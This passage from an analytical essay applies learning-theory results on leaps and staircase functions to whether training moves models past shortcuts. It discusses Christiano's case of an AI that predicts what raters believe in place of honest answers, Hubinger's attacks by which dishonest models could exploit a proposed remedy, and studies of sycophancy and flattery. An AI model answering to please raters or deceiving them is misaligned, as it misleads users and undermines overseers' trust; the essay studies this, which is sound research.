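Later work has shown that much of the difficulty comes from using each example only once and measuring squared error. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the target y = z³ − 3z, where z was the projection of 5,000 normally distributed inputs onto one hidden direction. After two steps on the same batch of 15,000 examples, the weights had clearly turned towards that direction, whereas a network given a fresh batch at each step learned nothing.

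The first step adds a small multiple of each example to a neuron's weights, in proportion to the example's label y. When the same example returns, the neuron's response to it already depends on y, so the second gradient also contains higher powers of y. One pass gives no early signal for this target because the average of yz is 0, but the average of y³z is 324, so the second gradient can provide one.

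Dandi and colleagues proved that reusing examples works for a broad class of functions, using a number of examples proportional to d. This refutes a side conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reuse could reduce the number of examples only to about d^(leap/2), but it does not affect the main conjecture about fresh examples. Some symmetric functions remain hard. The fourth Hermite polynomial and all its powers have the same value at z and −z, so no power of the label is correlated with z. Neither method learned that function in a fixed number of steps.

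*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) goes further for polynomials that depend on a single hidden direction. It shows that a two-layer network with reused batches can fit them closely from a number of examples nearly proportional to d, although the proof trains the layers separately and fixes a special schedule for the reuse. It is less clear how much ordinary repetition helps. Gradient flow, an idealised form of training that takes infinitely small steps on the whole dataset, reuses every example constantly. Yet the best known guarantees for it still have the old exponent, as *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) points out. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) reports that repeating a smaller dataset can speed up learning, and attributes the gain to biases in the sample.

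Changing the loss function can have a similar effect. In *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) showed that the leap depends on how training measures error. For example, the sum of the four possible three-bit products of x1, x2, x3 and x4 has leap 3 under squared error. An algorithm that learns from gradients then needs on the order of d³ queries, compared with on the order of d under absolute error.

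The reason is visible in the first update. With squared error, this update depends on the average of y times x1, which is 0. The gradient of absolute error keeps only the sign of the residual error. The sign of y, multiplied by x1, averages −1/8, and the same holds for the other three relevant bits, so the first update distinguishes all four from the irrelevant bits. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, does not have this advantage over squared error.

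Joshi and colleagues also checked that this result applies to actual training. For very wide two-layer networks on binary inputs, the leap computed for the chosen loss correctly distinguishes the functions SGD learns in a number of steps proportional to d from those on which it stalls.

Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, studied how many examples efficient methods need to find the relevant directions when inputs follow a bell curve. Their measure of difficulty, the generative leap k*, is defined for a learner that can apply any function to the label and to the directions it has already found before it looks for a correlation. They designed an algorithm that finds all the relevant directions from about d^(k*/2) examples, or about d when k* is 1 or 2, and proved that a large class of efficient methods cannot do so with fewer. Their algorithm is not SGD, so ordinary training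 won't necessarily match these figures.

The generative leap is at most 2 for all polynomials and for networks built from the ReLU activation function, however large their ordinary leap. Mixing the relevant inputs with a randomly chosen matrix also brings larger generative leaps down to at most 2 with probability 1. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) extends this work to learning with neural networks, for targets with a generative leap of 2 where one transformation of the label reveals every relevant direction.

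These results remove most of the dependence on d, but the constants can still be enormous. Damian and colleagues describe a case with r hidden directions where they expect the required number of examples to grow exponentially with r, even though the exponent of d is only 1.

### Why parities stay hard

A parity is a product of bits, so its label y is always +1 or −1. Because y² is always 1, any function of y has the form a + by and is no more informative than y. Accordingly, Joshi and colleagues found that for two-valued labels no choice of loss lowers the leap below its correlational value. The Gaussian version of a parity, the sign of a product of r inputs, has a generative leap of r. With d = 100 and r = 8, even the specially designed algorithm would need on the order of 100 million examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) reports that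 a variant of SGD using only the signs of the gradients matches the known lower bound for parities, which is the best such a method can do.

This restriction matters for evaluators that return only pass or fail. A pass-or-fail target can have a small leap. The three-bit majority vote, for example, has leap 1. But if the leap is large, transforming the label does not help.

Biased inputs can make parities easier to learn. Joshi and colleagues extended the leap to independent inputs with any distribution, and their definition implies that a parity's leap falls to 1 when its bits favour one value. Suppose each bit is +1 three-quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, so its average is ½. For the target y = x1x2x3, the average of y(x1 − ½) is then 3/16, compared with 0 for balanced bits. The network can therefore detect x1 before it has learned anything about x2 and x3.

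The signal shrinks quickly as the parity gets longer. For ten bits with the same bias it is about 0.0015, so the leap of 1 is a poor guide to the difficulty. The gain also depends on the target being a product of the raw bits. For example, the product (x1 − ½)(x2 − ½)(x3 − ½) still has leap 3 under squared error.

### The distance from large pretrained models

The leap describes networks that start with small random weights. A pretrained model already contains many features, so a leap counted in raw inputs may greatly overstate what it still has to find. The starting point can matter even without pretraining. Abbe and colleagues exclude specially designed networks from the conjecture because earlier work showed that they can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. They also cite a two-layer network that efficiently learns the product of all d input bits if its first-layer weights start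 with equal size and random sign. Researchers conjecture that the same network fails if those weights are drawn from a bell curve.

The theory also assumes that the target depends on a small, fixed number of inputs. The cost of fitting the target once the network has found those inputs is then a constant, which the formula ignores. Abbe and colleagues show what can go wrong with a target that depends on P inputs, where P is large:

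x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 + … + PxP + (a product of many of these bits)

Every bit appears on its own, so the leap is 1 and the network soon finds all the relevant inputs. It must then learn a long parity on them, which may be very hard, but this step adds no new bits and so does not raise the leap. Some targets with many features are easier to learn. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) lets the number of features grow with d and shows that gradient descent can still learn their sum from a polynomial number of examples, if the features point in different enough directions.

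The assumption that matters most for shortcuts is that the inputs are independent. A shortcut scores well because it is correlated with the intended behaviour, as ground colour is with the animal in the cow example, and independent, evenly balanced bits cannot substitute for one another in this way. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph and words in a sentence also depend strongly on one another. Abbe and colleagues leave such inputs to future work, and the more general leap of Joshi and colleagues still requires independence.

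## The staircase argument for intended behaviour, premise by premise

The staircase and leap results describe how a network fits a target function. Using them to reply to the pessimists requires further assumptions about what the evaluator rewards and which cases training contains. The resulting argument has four premises.

1. Steps: a series of small changes leads from the shortcut to the intended behaviour, and each change improves the score.
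2. Signal: the evaluator scores the intended behaviour above the shortcut often enough.
3. No blocking: learning the shortcut does not suppress further learning for longer than training lasts.
4. Top: the evaluator gives its highest score to the intended behaviour.

If all four premises hold, continued training moves the model from the shortcut to the intended behaviour. A toy setup with four versions lets us break the premises separately. The inputs are strings of balanced, independent bits (except in version C), the score is squared error, and the shortcut is to output x1. In three of the versions, the intended behaviour is the staircase t = x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3.

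| Version | Intended behaviour | Evaluator scores by | Training cases | Training leads to | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | t | t | all inputs | t | none |
| B | x1 + x2x3x4x5 | x1 + x2x3x4x5 | all inputs | x1, then a very long plateau | steps |
| C | t | t | only x2 = x3 = 1 | 3x1 | signal |
| D | t | t + x1x2x3x4 | all inputs | t + x1x2x3x4 | top |

None of the four versions breaks the no-blocking premise, which needs a different example.

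### Version A: the climb works

The value of t depends on x2 and x3 as follows. The last three columns give the squared error, against t, of three functions a network might compute.

| x2 | x3 | t | Error of x1 | Error of x1 + x1x2 | Error of 3x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3x1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | x1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | +1 | −x1 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| −1 | −1 | x1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | | | 2 | 1 | 6 |

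A network that has learned the shortcut is exactly right whenever x3 = −1 and off by 2 whenever x3 = +1. The remaining error causes the network to learn x1x2 and then x1x2x3. In 2023, Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network of 1,000 neurons on this target with 50 input bits, and its first-layer weights picked out the three relevant bits in fewer than 5,000 steps.

The middle function, x1 + x1x2, is not exactly right on any input, while the shortcut is exactly right on half of them. The middle function is still an improvement under squared error. But if the evaluator gave one point for an exact answer and nothing otherwise, the shortcut would score 50 per cent, the middle function 0 and t 100 per cent, so moving from the shortcut to the middle function would lower the score. Whether small rewarded steps exist therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the behaviour, which fits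 the finding by Joshi and colleagues that the difficulty of finding the relevant bits depends on the loss function.

Version A also favours the reply because x1 leaves two-thirds of the original error, which is too much for a convincing shortcut.

### Version B: a gap above the shortcut

In version B, the shortcut x1 is wrong in every training case, since it differs from the target x1 + x2x3x4x5 by exactly 1 on every input. The signal premise therefore clearly holds. But the residual error, x2x3x4x5, has no correlation with any function of fewer than four of those bits, so the leap is 4. By the conjectured formula, the network needs about a million steps with 100 input bits, compared with about 100 steps in version A.

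If the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of input bits, the error falls from 2 to 1 and stays there, just as training on x1 + x1x2x3 stalls after the model learns x1.

A network trained on x2x3x4x5 alone would need the same search, so learning x1 did not cause the stall. The no-blocking premise therefore still holds, but the steps premise fails. Including the shortcut in the harder term would not help, because x1 + x1x2x3x4x5 also has leap 4.

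Compare this target:

x1 + x2 + x2x3 + x2x3x4 + x2x3x4x5

It has leap 1, and a network can reach its last term step by step without using x1. The reply therefore needs only a weaker first premise than the one above. Training needs some route of small rewarded steps to the intended behaviour, but the route need not start from the shortcut, provided that the shortcut does not interfere.

The size of the gap also depends on how the examples are generated. The million-step figure is for independent examples. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2026) studies examples generated by a random walk, where each input either repeats the previous one or differs from it in a single bit. In version B, flipping x4 changes the target by 2, while flipping an irrelevant bit leaves the target unchanged, so the relevant bits can be identified one by one by comparing consecutive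 examples.

Cornacchia and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can exploit this. They start training with a loss that compares the change in the target between consecutive examples with the change in the network's output. To learn any function of a fixed number of bits, each with enough influence on the output, the network then needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of input bits. In the proof, they train the two layers separately and use ordinary squared error for the second. They also proved that noisy gradient descent with large batches and a standard convex loss, such as squared error on single examples, gains no comparable advantage from the same data. A developer might therefore close a gap by changing both the order of the examples and the loss, without changing the intended behaviour, but changing the order alone may not be enough.

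### Version C: cases that never separate the two

Version C keeps the intended behaviour and the evaluator from version A, but removes three-quarters of the inputs, leaving only those where x2 and x3 are both 1. On these inputs, all three terms of t equal x1, so t equals 3x1. A network that outputs 3x1 has zero error on every training case, so training doesn't change it any further.

Over all inputs, 3x1 has an average error of 6, twice that of a network that always outputs 0. It has the wrong sign when x2 = −1 and x3 = +1. The network passes through x1 on the way to 3x1, and the average error of x1 over all inputs is only 2. The last part of training therefore moves the network further from the intended behaviour, even though the evaluator has made no mistakes.

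The intended behaviour also fits the training cases perfectly, so the top premise holds, but only as a tie with many other functions. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe the general case in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. If a bit xi always equals 1 in training, then adding (1 − xi)Δ(x) to a function leaves all its training outputs unchanged, for any function Δ. In version C, 3x1x2 and 3x1x2x3 fit as well as t does. They write that "all bets are off" on inputs that never occur in training, unless something gives the learner an incentive to get them right. The training method's bias then determines which fitting function is learned, and a bias towards the min-degree interpolator, the fitting function with the least weight on high-degree monomials, would select 3x1.

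Because the signal premise fails, the steps premise fails too. The formula for t still contains a staircase, but no move from 3x1 towards t improves the score, which is already perfect.

Many training sets lie between versions A and C. Suppose that a share q of the cases comes from all inputs, as in A, and that the rest have x2 = x3 = 1, as in C. The network's best output using x1 alone is (3 − 2q)x1, which leaves an error of 6q − 4q². The correlation between the residual error and x1x2, the next step, is 3q − 2q².

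| Share of cases from all inputs (q) | Best output using only x1 | Error left | Correlation with the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (version A) | x1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.8x1 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 2.98x1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0% (version C) | 3x1 | 0 | 0 |

At 1 per cent, using x1 alone removes more than 99 per cent of the initial error, so it is a real shortcut. The signal for the next step remains, at about 3 per cent of its strength in version A. But the staircase theorems assume independent bits, and the skew in the data that makes the shortcut so good also makes x2 and x3 depend on each other. The theorems therefore apply to version A, where the shortcut is poor, but not to the mixtures where it works well.

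### How a shortcut can block learning

In versions A, B and D, learning x1 never reduces the remaining error on another term, because the monomials are uncorrelated. This may not hold when training uses a different loss and a correlated shortcut.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network trained with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. The label indicates whether two bits differ. A third bit, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a small fraction λ of the training examples.

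The network learns the third bit first, and its reliance on that bit grows exponentially. It soon becomes confident in the cases where this shortcut works, so the corrections from those cases shrink. Those cases also contain nearly all the evidence for the two-bit rule, but the network stops learning the rule from them because it already gets them right using the third bit.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that this can make training fail even when it runs for as long as would normally be enough. Their theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of input bits, d, grows. After about as many steps as a network needs to learn the two-bit rule without a shortcut, accuracy approaches 100 per cent where the shortcut works and zero where it fails. The theorem covers only training of about that length, so it does not show that the network would never learn the rule.

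For a fixed λ they offer a simplified model of a single neuron. The shortcut settles at a steady strength, and the two-bit rule then grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

until it overtakes the shortcut. Suppose that the neuron's weight on the two-bit rule starts at 0.001 and that the learning rate is 0.05. By their formula, the rule overtakes the shortcut after about 370 steps when the shortcut fails in 10 per cent of cases, 1,700 steps when it fails in 1 per cent, and 11,400 steps when it fails in 0.1 per cent. Whether the no-blocking premise holds then depends on how long the developer can afford to train. Unlike the gap in version B, this delay comes from the shortcut itself, and more cases in which the shortcut fails would shorten it.

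### Version D: one step too far

The evaluator in version D sees every kind of input but has a systematic fault: it scores by t + x1x2x3x4, and the developer never wanted the last term. The training target is therefore a valid staircase with four steps, and the network learns all four, including the unwanted one.

| What the network has learned | Error according to the evaluator | Error against the intended behaviour |
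|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 3 |
| x1 | 3 | 2 |
| x1 + x1x2 | 2 | 1 |
| t | 1 | 0 |
| t + x1x2x3x4 | 0 | 1 |

In 2022, Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 neurons and 100 input bits on this four-term function. Averaged over ten runs, the network learned the terms in order of degree until almost no error remained. This was the result they wanted, but for a developer who wanted t, the same run would reach the intended behaviour and then move away from it.

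The developer could not tell from the loss curve when to stop. Each of the four terms lowers the evaluator's error by 1, so the harmful drop looks like the three useful ones. To stop at the right moment, the developer would need some other way to recognise the intended behaviour, and could have used that to correct the evaluator.

Random mistakes are less dangerous. The staircase theorem allows independent label noise that averages zero, such as the errors of a careless rater who sometimes scores too high and sometimes too low. These errors cancel over many examples, and the network still learns t. But the error in version D recurs on the same inputs, so it is part of the function the network learns.

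A systematic mistake can also be too hard to learn. Suppose the evaluator scored by t + x4x5x6x7. The faulty term brings in four new bits at once, so with 100 input bits the network would learn t quickly and then plateau for about a million steps. The top premise would still be false, yet most training runs of practical length would end at the intended behaviour. The kind of gap that makes training fail in version B would here keep the network from learning the mistake. The four premises are therefore sufficient for the conclusion, but the last is stricter than necessary. It would be enough that training can't reach a higher-scoring behaviour before it stops.

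### The function being fitted

Two developers could both train on the evaluator from version D, one wanting t + x1x2x3x4 and the other wanting t. If they use the same examples and starting weights, they get identical loss curves and networks. Only the first developer has succeeded, but we can't determine that from any theorem about the training run.

The training labels come from a target function, so the theorems cover the intended behaviour only if it is that function. They can show that a network will learn the target, how long learning will take and which gaps will delay it. They can therefore support the premises about steps and blocking.

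That support is limited because the theorems assume independent inputs and define leaps in terms of the target's monomials. Nobody can write "answer honestly" as a sum of monomials in the bits of a question.

A better theorem about staircases would not help establish the other two premises. One is that the evaluator prefers the intended behaviour to the shortcut often enough, which depends on the training cases and how the evaluator judges them. The other is that no other behaviour scores higher, which depends on the evaluator's mistakes. In version D, a stronger guarantee that training reaches its target only makes the overshoot more certain.

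The pessimists' arguments can be divided the same way. Gradient starvation is an objection to the no-blocking premise, and the theorems are at least relevant to it. Yudkowsky's point that reality does not "hit back" against a wrong goal describes version C. Cotra's argument about mistaken raters fits version D. In Christiano's example of the question-answering AI, both failures occur together.

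## Whether shortcuts and intended behaviour share parts

The steps premise is easiest to satisfy when the shortcut is part of the intended behaviour, as x1 is part of x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on human ratings and wants it to give correct answers. The chatbot first learns to write fluent text about the question's subject. This is a shortcut because raters prefer such text to gibberish, but it can still be false. A correct answer also has to be fluent and relevant, so the chatbot can keep everything it has learned when it goes on to learn accuracy.

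Flattery, by contrast, corresponds to a bit such as x9 in the toy examples, which isn't part of the intended behaviour. If raters give higher marks to answers that compliment them, the chatbot learns to praise their questions, which teaches it nothing about kidney disease. Learning to flatter needn't stop the chatbot from becoming accurate, but it isn't a step towards accuracy.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for such differences inside trained language models. They used simple sums and facts that the models demonstrably knew, paired with a user's claim that was right or wrong. For each behaviour, they calculated a direction by subtracting the model's average internal activity without the behaviour from its average activity with it. They compared these directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

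The directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical in the early layers, with a similarity of about 0.99, but nearly unrelated by layer 25, at about 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Strengthening or weakening one direction left the other behaviours mostly unchanged.

Flattery looks like a separate part, while agreeing with a user's mistake shares its early stages with agreeing when the user is right. Training may need to add little for the model to correct such mistakes, because the model already represents the right answer and only has to use it. But the measurements come from finished models, so they don't show the order in which training produced these parts or whether learning one helped with learning another.

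At a low enough level, almost all behaviours share parts. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes an image classifier whose dog-head detector combines simpler detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same edge detectors help recognise wheels, faces and buildings. In the cow example, a network would probably use some of the same early detectors for the ground and the animal, even if it later processed the two in separate subnetworks. The steps premise depends on how much is still missing once the network has the shortcut, and on whether each addition raises the score.

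### Christiano's reason to expect a separate part

Christiano's worry applies even though his two policies share nearly all their parts. He imagines an AI that watches video of the past few days and answers questions such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Both policies need a detailed model of the world, and a good model includes people. The instrumental policy only has to look up what a person would answer in that model. The honest policy has to translate from the AI's own representation into ordinary language, so it needs a mapping from words to what they refer to.

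He illustrated the argument with invented figures of a trillion bits for the world model, 10,000 for the honest translation, and 1,000 for looking up the human answer. The honest policy then shares all but one hundred-millionth of its content with the instrumental policy, which uses the lookup. But a learner that prefers shorter descriptions still favours the instrumental policy by 9,000 bits, and each bit doubles the odds. Training also stalls at the lookup, because once the AI predicts human answers perfectly, learning what "tree" refers to can't improve its score on questions that people answer correctly.

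In a later variant, Christiano dropped the assumption that the AI already has a predictor of people. The AI might represent the world in such unfamiliar terms that the easiest way for it to answer questions is to work out what a camera would show, and then what a person would conclude from the footage. If someone has hacked the camera to show a cat, the AI reports a cat, even though its own model represents the hack. Christiano was not sure that this indirect route is the simpler one.

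Both versions compare the lengths of finished policies, whereas SGD learns a policy step by step. It could learn a 10,000-bit translation as a long staircase, since a network that knows what half the words refer to can answer more questions than one that knows none. But those steps reduce the loss only while the network still makes errors on the questions. On this view, the honest translation is much easier to learn before the AI can predict people's answers than afterwards.

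### Making the honest part pay for itself

Christiano's proposed remedy is to learn the translation first. The network has two outputs, one for honest answers and one for predicted human answers. The first stage of training determines both outputs and half of the world model, but none of the facts about how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest of the world model, including those facts, and accepts only versions in which the two outputs agree on a set of trusted questions.

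The agreement condition is what saves the bits. If correct use of language takes 10,000 bits to specify, then only about one in 2^10,000 randomly chosen models of people would use language correctly. Ruling out the others makes the model of people 10,000 bits cheaper to specify. With N for the trillion bits of the world model, the total is

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

which is what the instrumental policy costs on its own. The honest part has paid for itself by constraining the model of people.

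This only removes the honest policy's handicap. To give it an advantage, Christiano would add cases where an ordinary labeller makes a mistake and a more careful process, using more footage and help from other AI systems, catches it. He thought it unlikely that many details of the scheme would hold up.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the proposal with him, described its problems in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He first asked whether the remedy was needed. A world model that includes people must contain a lot of information about language, which an honest translation could reuse. Hubinger thought it very plausible that this reuse alone would remove the honest translation's disadvantage. It would fail to do so if the AI modelled people neuron by neuron, because the information about language would be hard to extract. It would also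 fail if the AI's model of human reasoning included human biases, because the simplest translation would copy the resulting mistakes.

Hubinger assumed that the remedy is necessary and looked for dishonest models that could exploit it. One problem is that the savings depend on keeping the facts about people in the second group of weights, and a network might be simpler if it spread its computation evenly over both groups.

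A more serious problem is that a dishonest model can use the same mechanism to shorten its own description. It can specify a condition that must hold across the training data, for instance that one half of each input be predictable from the other half. That condition might determine most of the world model, including language, and leave the honest translation with no reduction in description length to offset its own. Hubinger judged this probably the most damaging attack on the original scheme.

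Checking agreement on all possible inputs, not just the training data, blocks that attack but allows others. The network now needs a test for which questions a person could understand, since the two outputs should disagree on the rest. It can then fill in its model of people with someone who understands nothing, so the test exempts every question from the agreement check. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and considered it basically fatal to the revised scheme. A possible fix is to pick a large set of questions about basic facts without using the model of people, which he didn't think would be especially hard.

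These attacks show that it is hard to make a bias towards short descriptions favour honesty. None of them shows that ordinary training ends in the instrumental policy, and, like Christiano's original argument, they leave open which policy SGD would reach first.

### What a pretrained model already has

How hard it is to add a missing part also depends on where training starts. *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022) proves that noisy gradient descent on a fully connected network with standard random initial weights cannot learn a function of bits in polynomial time unless the untrained network is already noticeably correlated with that function.

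The theorem does not cover pretrained networks, but the earlier calculation for x1x2x3x4 suggests how much pretraining could speed up learning. Weights that started at 0.1 needed about 500,000 steps. If pretraining had left them at 0.5, the same formula gives about 15,000 steps. If pretraining had produced a feature that already computes the product, the network would only need to learn to use that feature.

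Pretraining on human writing plausibly supplies much of what honest translation requires, because the text describes the world in human terms. The 2023 argument against deceptive alignment relied on this claim. But pretraining also directly trains a model to predict what people write, which is the part the instrumental policy requires. Even if a pretrained model has little left to learn to translate honestly, it may have even less to learn to predict the rater.

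Researchers are still studying how much post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) adds to a model. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and then mainly learns which style of answer to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) restates this in terms of the shortest program that gets a given performance out of a model, a measure similar to Christiano's count of bits. In tests on two open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, the pretrained models could already perform strongly, but they needed much more added information, in the form of longer programs, than they did after post-training.

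In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine base models with versions trained to reason at length. They identified a handful of reasoning behaviours, such as checking an intermediate result, and searched for directions that would induce each one in the base model. They then built hybrids in which the base model wrote the answer and the trained model only determined when to switch on each behaviour.

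On mathematics problems, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap for the four models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent for the four trained to imitate another model's solutions. Reinforcement learning seems to have mostly taught models when to use abilities they already had, whereas imitation taught them new ones. However, all four reinforcement-learning models came from one project and all four imitation-trained models from another, so other differences between the projects could have affected the results.

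Some earlier evidence for new features may also be an artefact of the method used to find them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) re-examined features that a standard method had labelled as unique to chat-trained models, and found most of the labels doubtful. The model before chat training can also contain such a feature, but the method represents it there as a combination of other features.

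Reuse works best when the model has some of the parts but not all. In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included a limited number of moderately hard problems. In that case, it added more than 22 percentage points to the share of much harder problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. The gain was modest when pretraining already covered most of the material.

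This evidence makes it plausible that the remaining steps are small for skills like mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about honesty, because a correct mathematical solution scores well but an honest answer does not if the rater believes it is wrong.

### How designers can add steps

If a part is missing, designers can teach it first. Many developers now add mid-training, a stage of training on selected data between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (2026) reports that mid-training and reinforcement learning together raised average scores on six benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Mid-training contributed 14 to 18 points and reinforcement learning another 8 to 12. Without mid-training, most models still scored near zero on AIME, a mathematics competition, after reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests choosing mid-training data for the skills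 that later training will need to combine, not only for its immediate effect on scores.

When a model first sees data can matter even if it doesn't noticeably change the model's score. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained small language models on text about music and then on chemistry. Models that had seen some of the music text during pretraining did about as well on it after post-training as those that had not, but they forgot less of it during the chemistry stage. The suggested explanation is that early exposure gives an ability its own specialised features, so two models with the same score may rely on different parts.

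A curriculum, which presents easier training cases before harder ones, can create steps without changing the target. In their 2024 paper on unseen inputs, Abbe and colleagues tested one called Degree-Curriculum, which sorts strings by how many of their bits are −1. The network trains on strings with few −1s until its error falls below a threshold, then on a larger set that allows more −1s, and so on until it trains on the whole training set.

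The target x1x2x3 shows why this works. On strings with at most one −1 among these three bits, the product equals x1 + x2 + x3 − 2, so the network can fit the first stage with single bits and find all three by doing so. On strings with two −1s, that formula gives −3 instead of +1, and the error pushes the network to learn products of the bits it has already found. For the full 16-bit product, Abbe and colleagues used four stages, allowing up to 4, 8, 12 and 16 bits to be −1, and the network needed fewer examples than without the curriculum. With 30 stages, the network learned the 30-bit product, which the same network failed to learn without a curriculum even with 100,000 examples.

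Easy cases may be rare. Only about three in 100 million random 30-bit strings have at most one −1, so a designer may have to create them deliberately. The curriculum also depends on correct labels for the hard cases. The formula x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 is a perfect shortcut in the first stage, and it becomes a step towards the intended behaviour only because the next stage includes labelled examples where it fails. A developer who wants a model to answer honestly can begin with easy questions, but has no reliable labels for the ones that people can't answer.

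Partial credit adds steps by changing the score. An automatic test might give some marks to a program that compiles, more if it passes simple cases, and full marks if it passes every case. This is safe as long as the intended behaviour earns every mark, as a correct program does here. Marks for length would not be safe, because the best answer is sometimes short. In reinforcement learning, a system may also find ways to collect the smaller rewards indefinitely.

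Designers can also supervise intermediate steps. A network trained only on the final value of x1x2⋯x10 has to find all ten bits at once. If the designer also labels the running products x1, x1x2, x1x2x3 and so on, and the network can read its own earlier outputs, it only has to find the previous product and one new bit at each step. But the designer has to know the right intermediate values, and nobody can yet write them down for the translation from an AI's world model into English.

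### Looking for a leap in a real model

There appears to be no published measurement of the leap for a behaviour such as honest answering. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *ProxySPEX*, which tested the outputs of trained models for staircase structure. They hid different combinations of words or image patches and expanded the model's output as a sum of monomials, with one bit for each word or patch. For each of the largest terms, they measured what share of the terms formed by removing one bit were also among the largest. In 20 samples from a sentiment classifier and an image-captioning task, the average share was consistently above 80 per cent.

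That figure somewhat overstates the support for the staircase idea. A term with a single word passes automatically if the constant term is large, so a model that mostly adds up the effects of separate words would score well. The test also describes what a finished model computes on one input at a time, so it doesn't show that the model learned the shorter terms first during training, or that they helped it learn the longer ones.

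In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the order in which language models with 410 million to 13 billion weights learned tasks during pretraining. They used 53 simple tasks and 38 that chain simple ones together, such as turning "write" into "WRITING". The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the models learned the combined task no earlier than its components. In 19 they learned it before one component, and in three they learned it before both.

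The exceptions suggest that the parts people see in a task aren't always the parts a model uses. The 54 cases are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a model might learn a simple task first only because it's easier. Abbe and colleagues ran a better test in 2021. When they removed the nine lower terms from the target, the same network failed to learn the tenth.

To run a comparable experiment on a language model, researchers would withhold a suspected intermediate skill from some training runs and measure how much longer the harder skill takes to learn. They would need a list of the features the model has at the start, and a description of both the shortcut and the intended behaviour in terms of those features. They would also have to repeat the runs with different numbers of irrelevant features, because the leap describes how fast the waiting time grows with that number. This looks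 feasible for the task of turning "write" into "WRITING". For honest answering, they would also need correct labels for questions that people get wrong, because those are the questions where the honest answer differs from the predicted human answer.

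## Learning past a shortcut that sometimes fails

Supervised learning with correct labels is an easier case than honest answering. If the shortcut fails in some training cases, as ground colour does when a cow stands on a beach, the evaluator scores the intended behaviour above the shortcut, so the signal premise holds at least weakly. The remaining question is whether a few failures are enough to move a network past a shortcut it has already learned.

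### An experiment with a planted shortcut

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built a dataset to study this question. Each input is a string of bits. One group of bits determines the label through a rule called the core feature, which represents the intended behaviour. A separate group determines the output of a simpler rule, the shortcut, and the remaining bits are irrelevant. For an agreement rate of 90 per cent, they drew nine-tenths of the strings from those where the two rules agree and the rest from those where they disagree.

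The experiments used two kinds of rule, parities and staircases. In the main parity version, the shortcut is the product of 4 bits and the core feature is the product of 10 others. In the main staircase version, the shortcut is a 7-step staircase and the core feature is a 14-step staircase. Each staircase outputs −1 if its sum is negative and +1 otherwise, so it can serve as a label.

The network had two layers and 100 neurons. It trained with cross-entropy on fresh examples, 64 at a time. Qiu and colleagues tracked two measures:

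- **Core correlation** measures how well the network's answers match the core feature on balanced data, where the shortcut is right only half the time. A perfect network scores 1, and a network that uses only the shortcut scores 0.
- **Decoded correlation** measures whether the network represents a rule at all, even if its answers don't depend on it. The researchers freeze every layer except the last, retrain the last layer on balanced data to output the rule, and measure how well it does.

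In the parity version, the network's answers first matched the shortcut and only later the core feature. Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning. The delay changed little as the agreement rate rose to about 80 per cent, then increased steeply. Even at 99 per cent, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

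At least for this small network, that last result contradicts the pessimist's fourth step, that training ends with the shortcut in place. But the result depended on an unlimited supply of new examples. With fixed training sets of 20,000 to 60,000 strings, strong shortcuts made the network's final performance worse, and many of the parity runs settled at a low core correlation. A likely reason is that a network can memorise a small number of exceptions, which then leave no error for training to correct. In a set of 20,000 strings with 99 per cent agreement, the shortcut fails on only 200.

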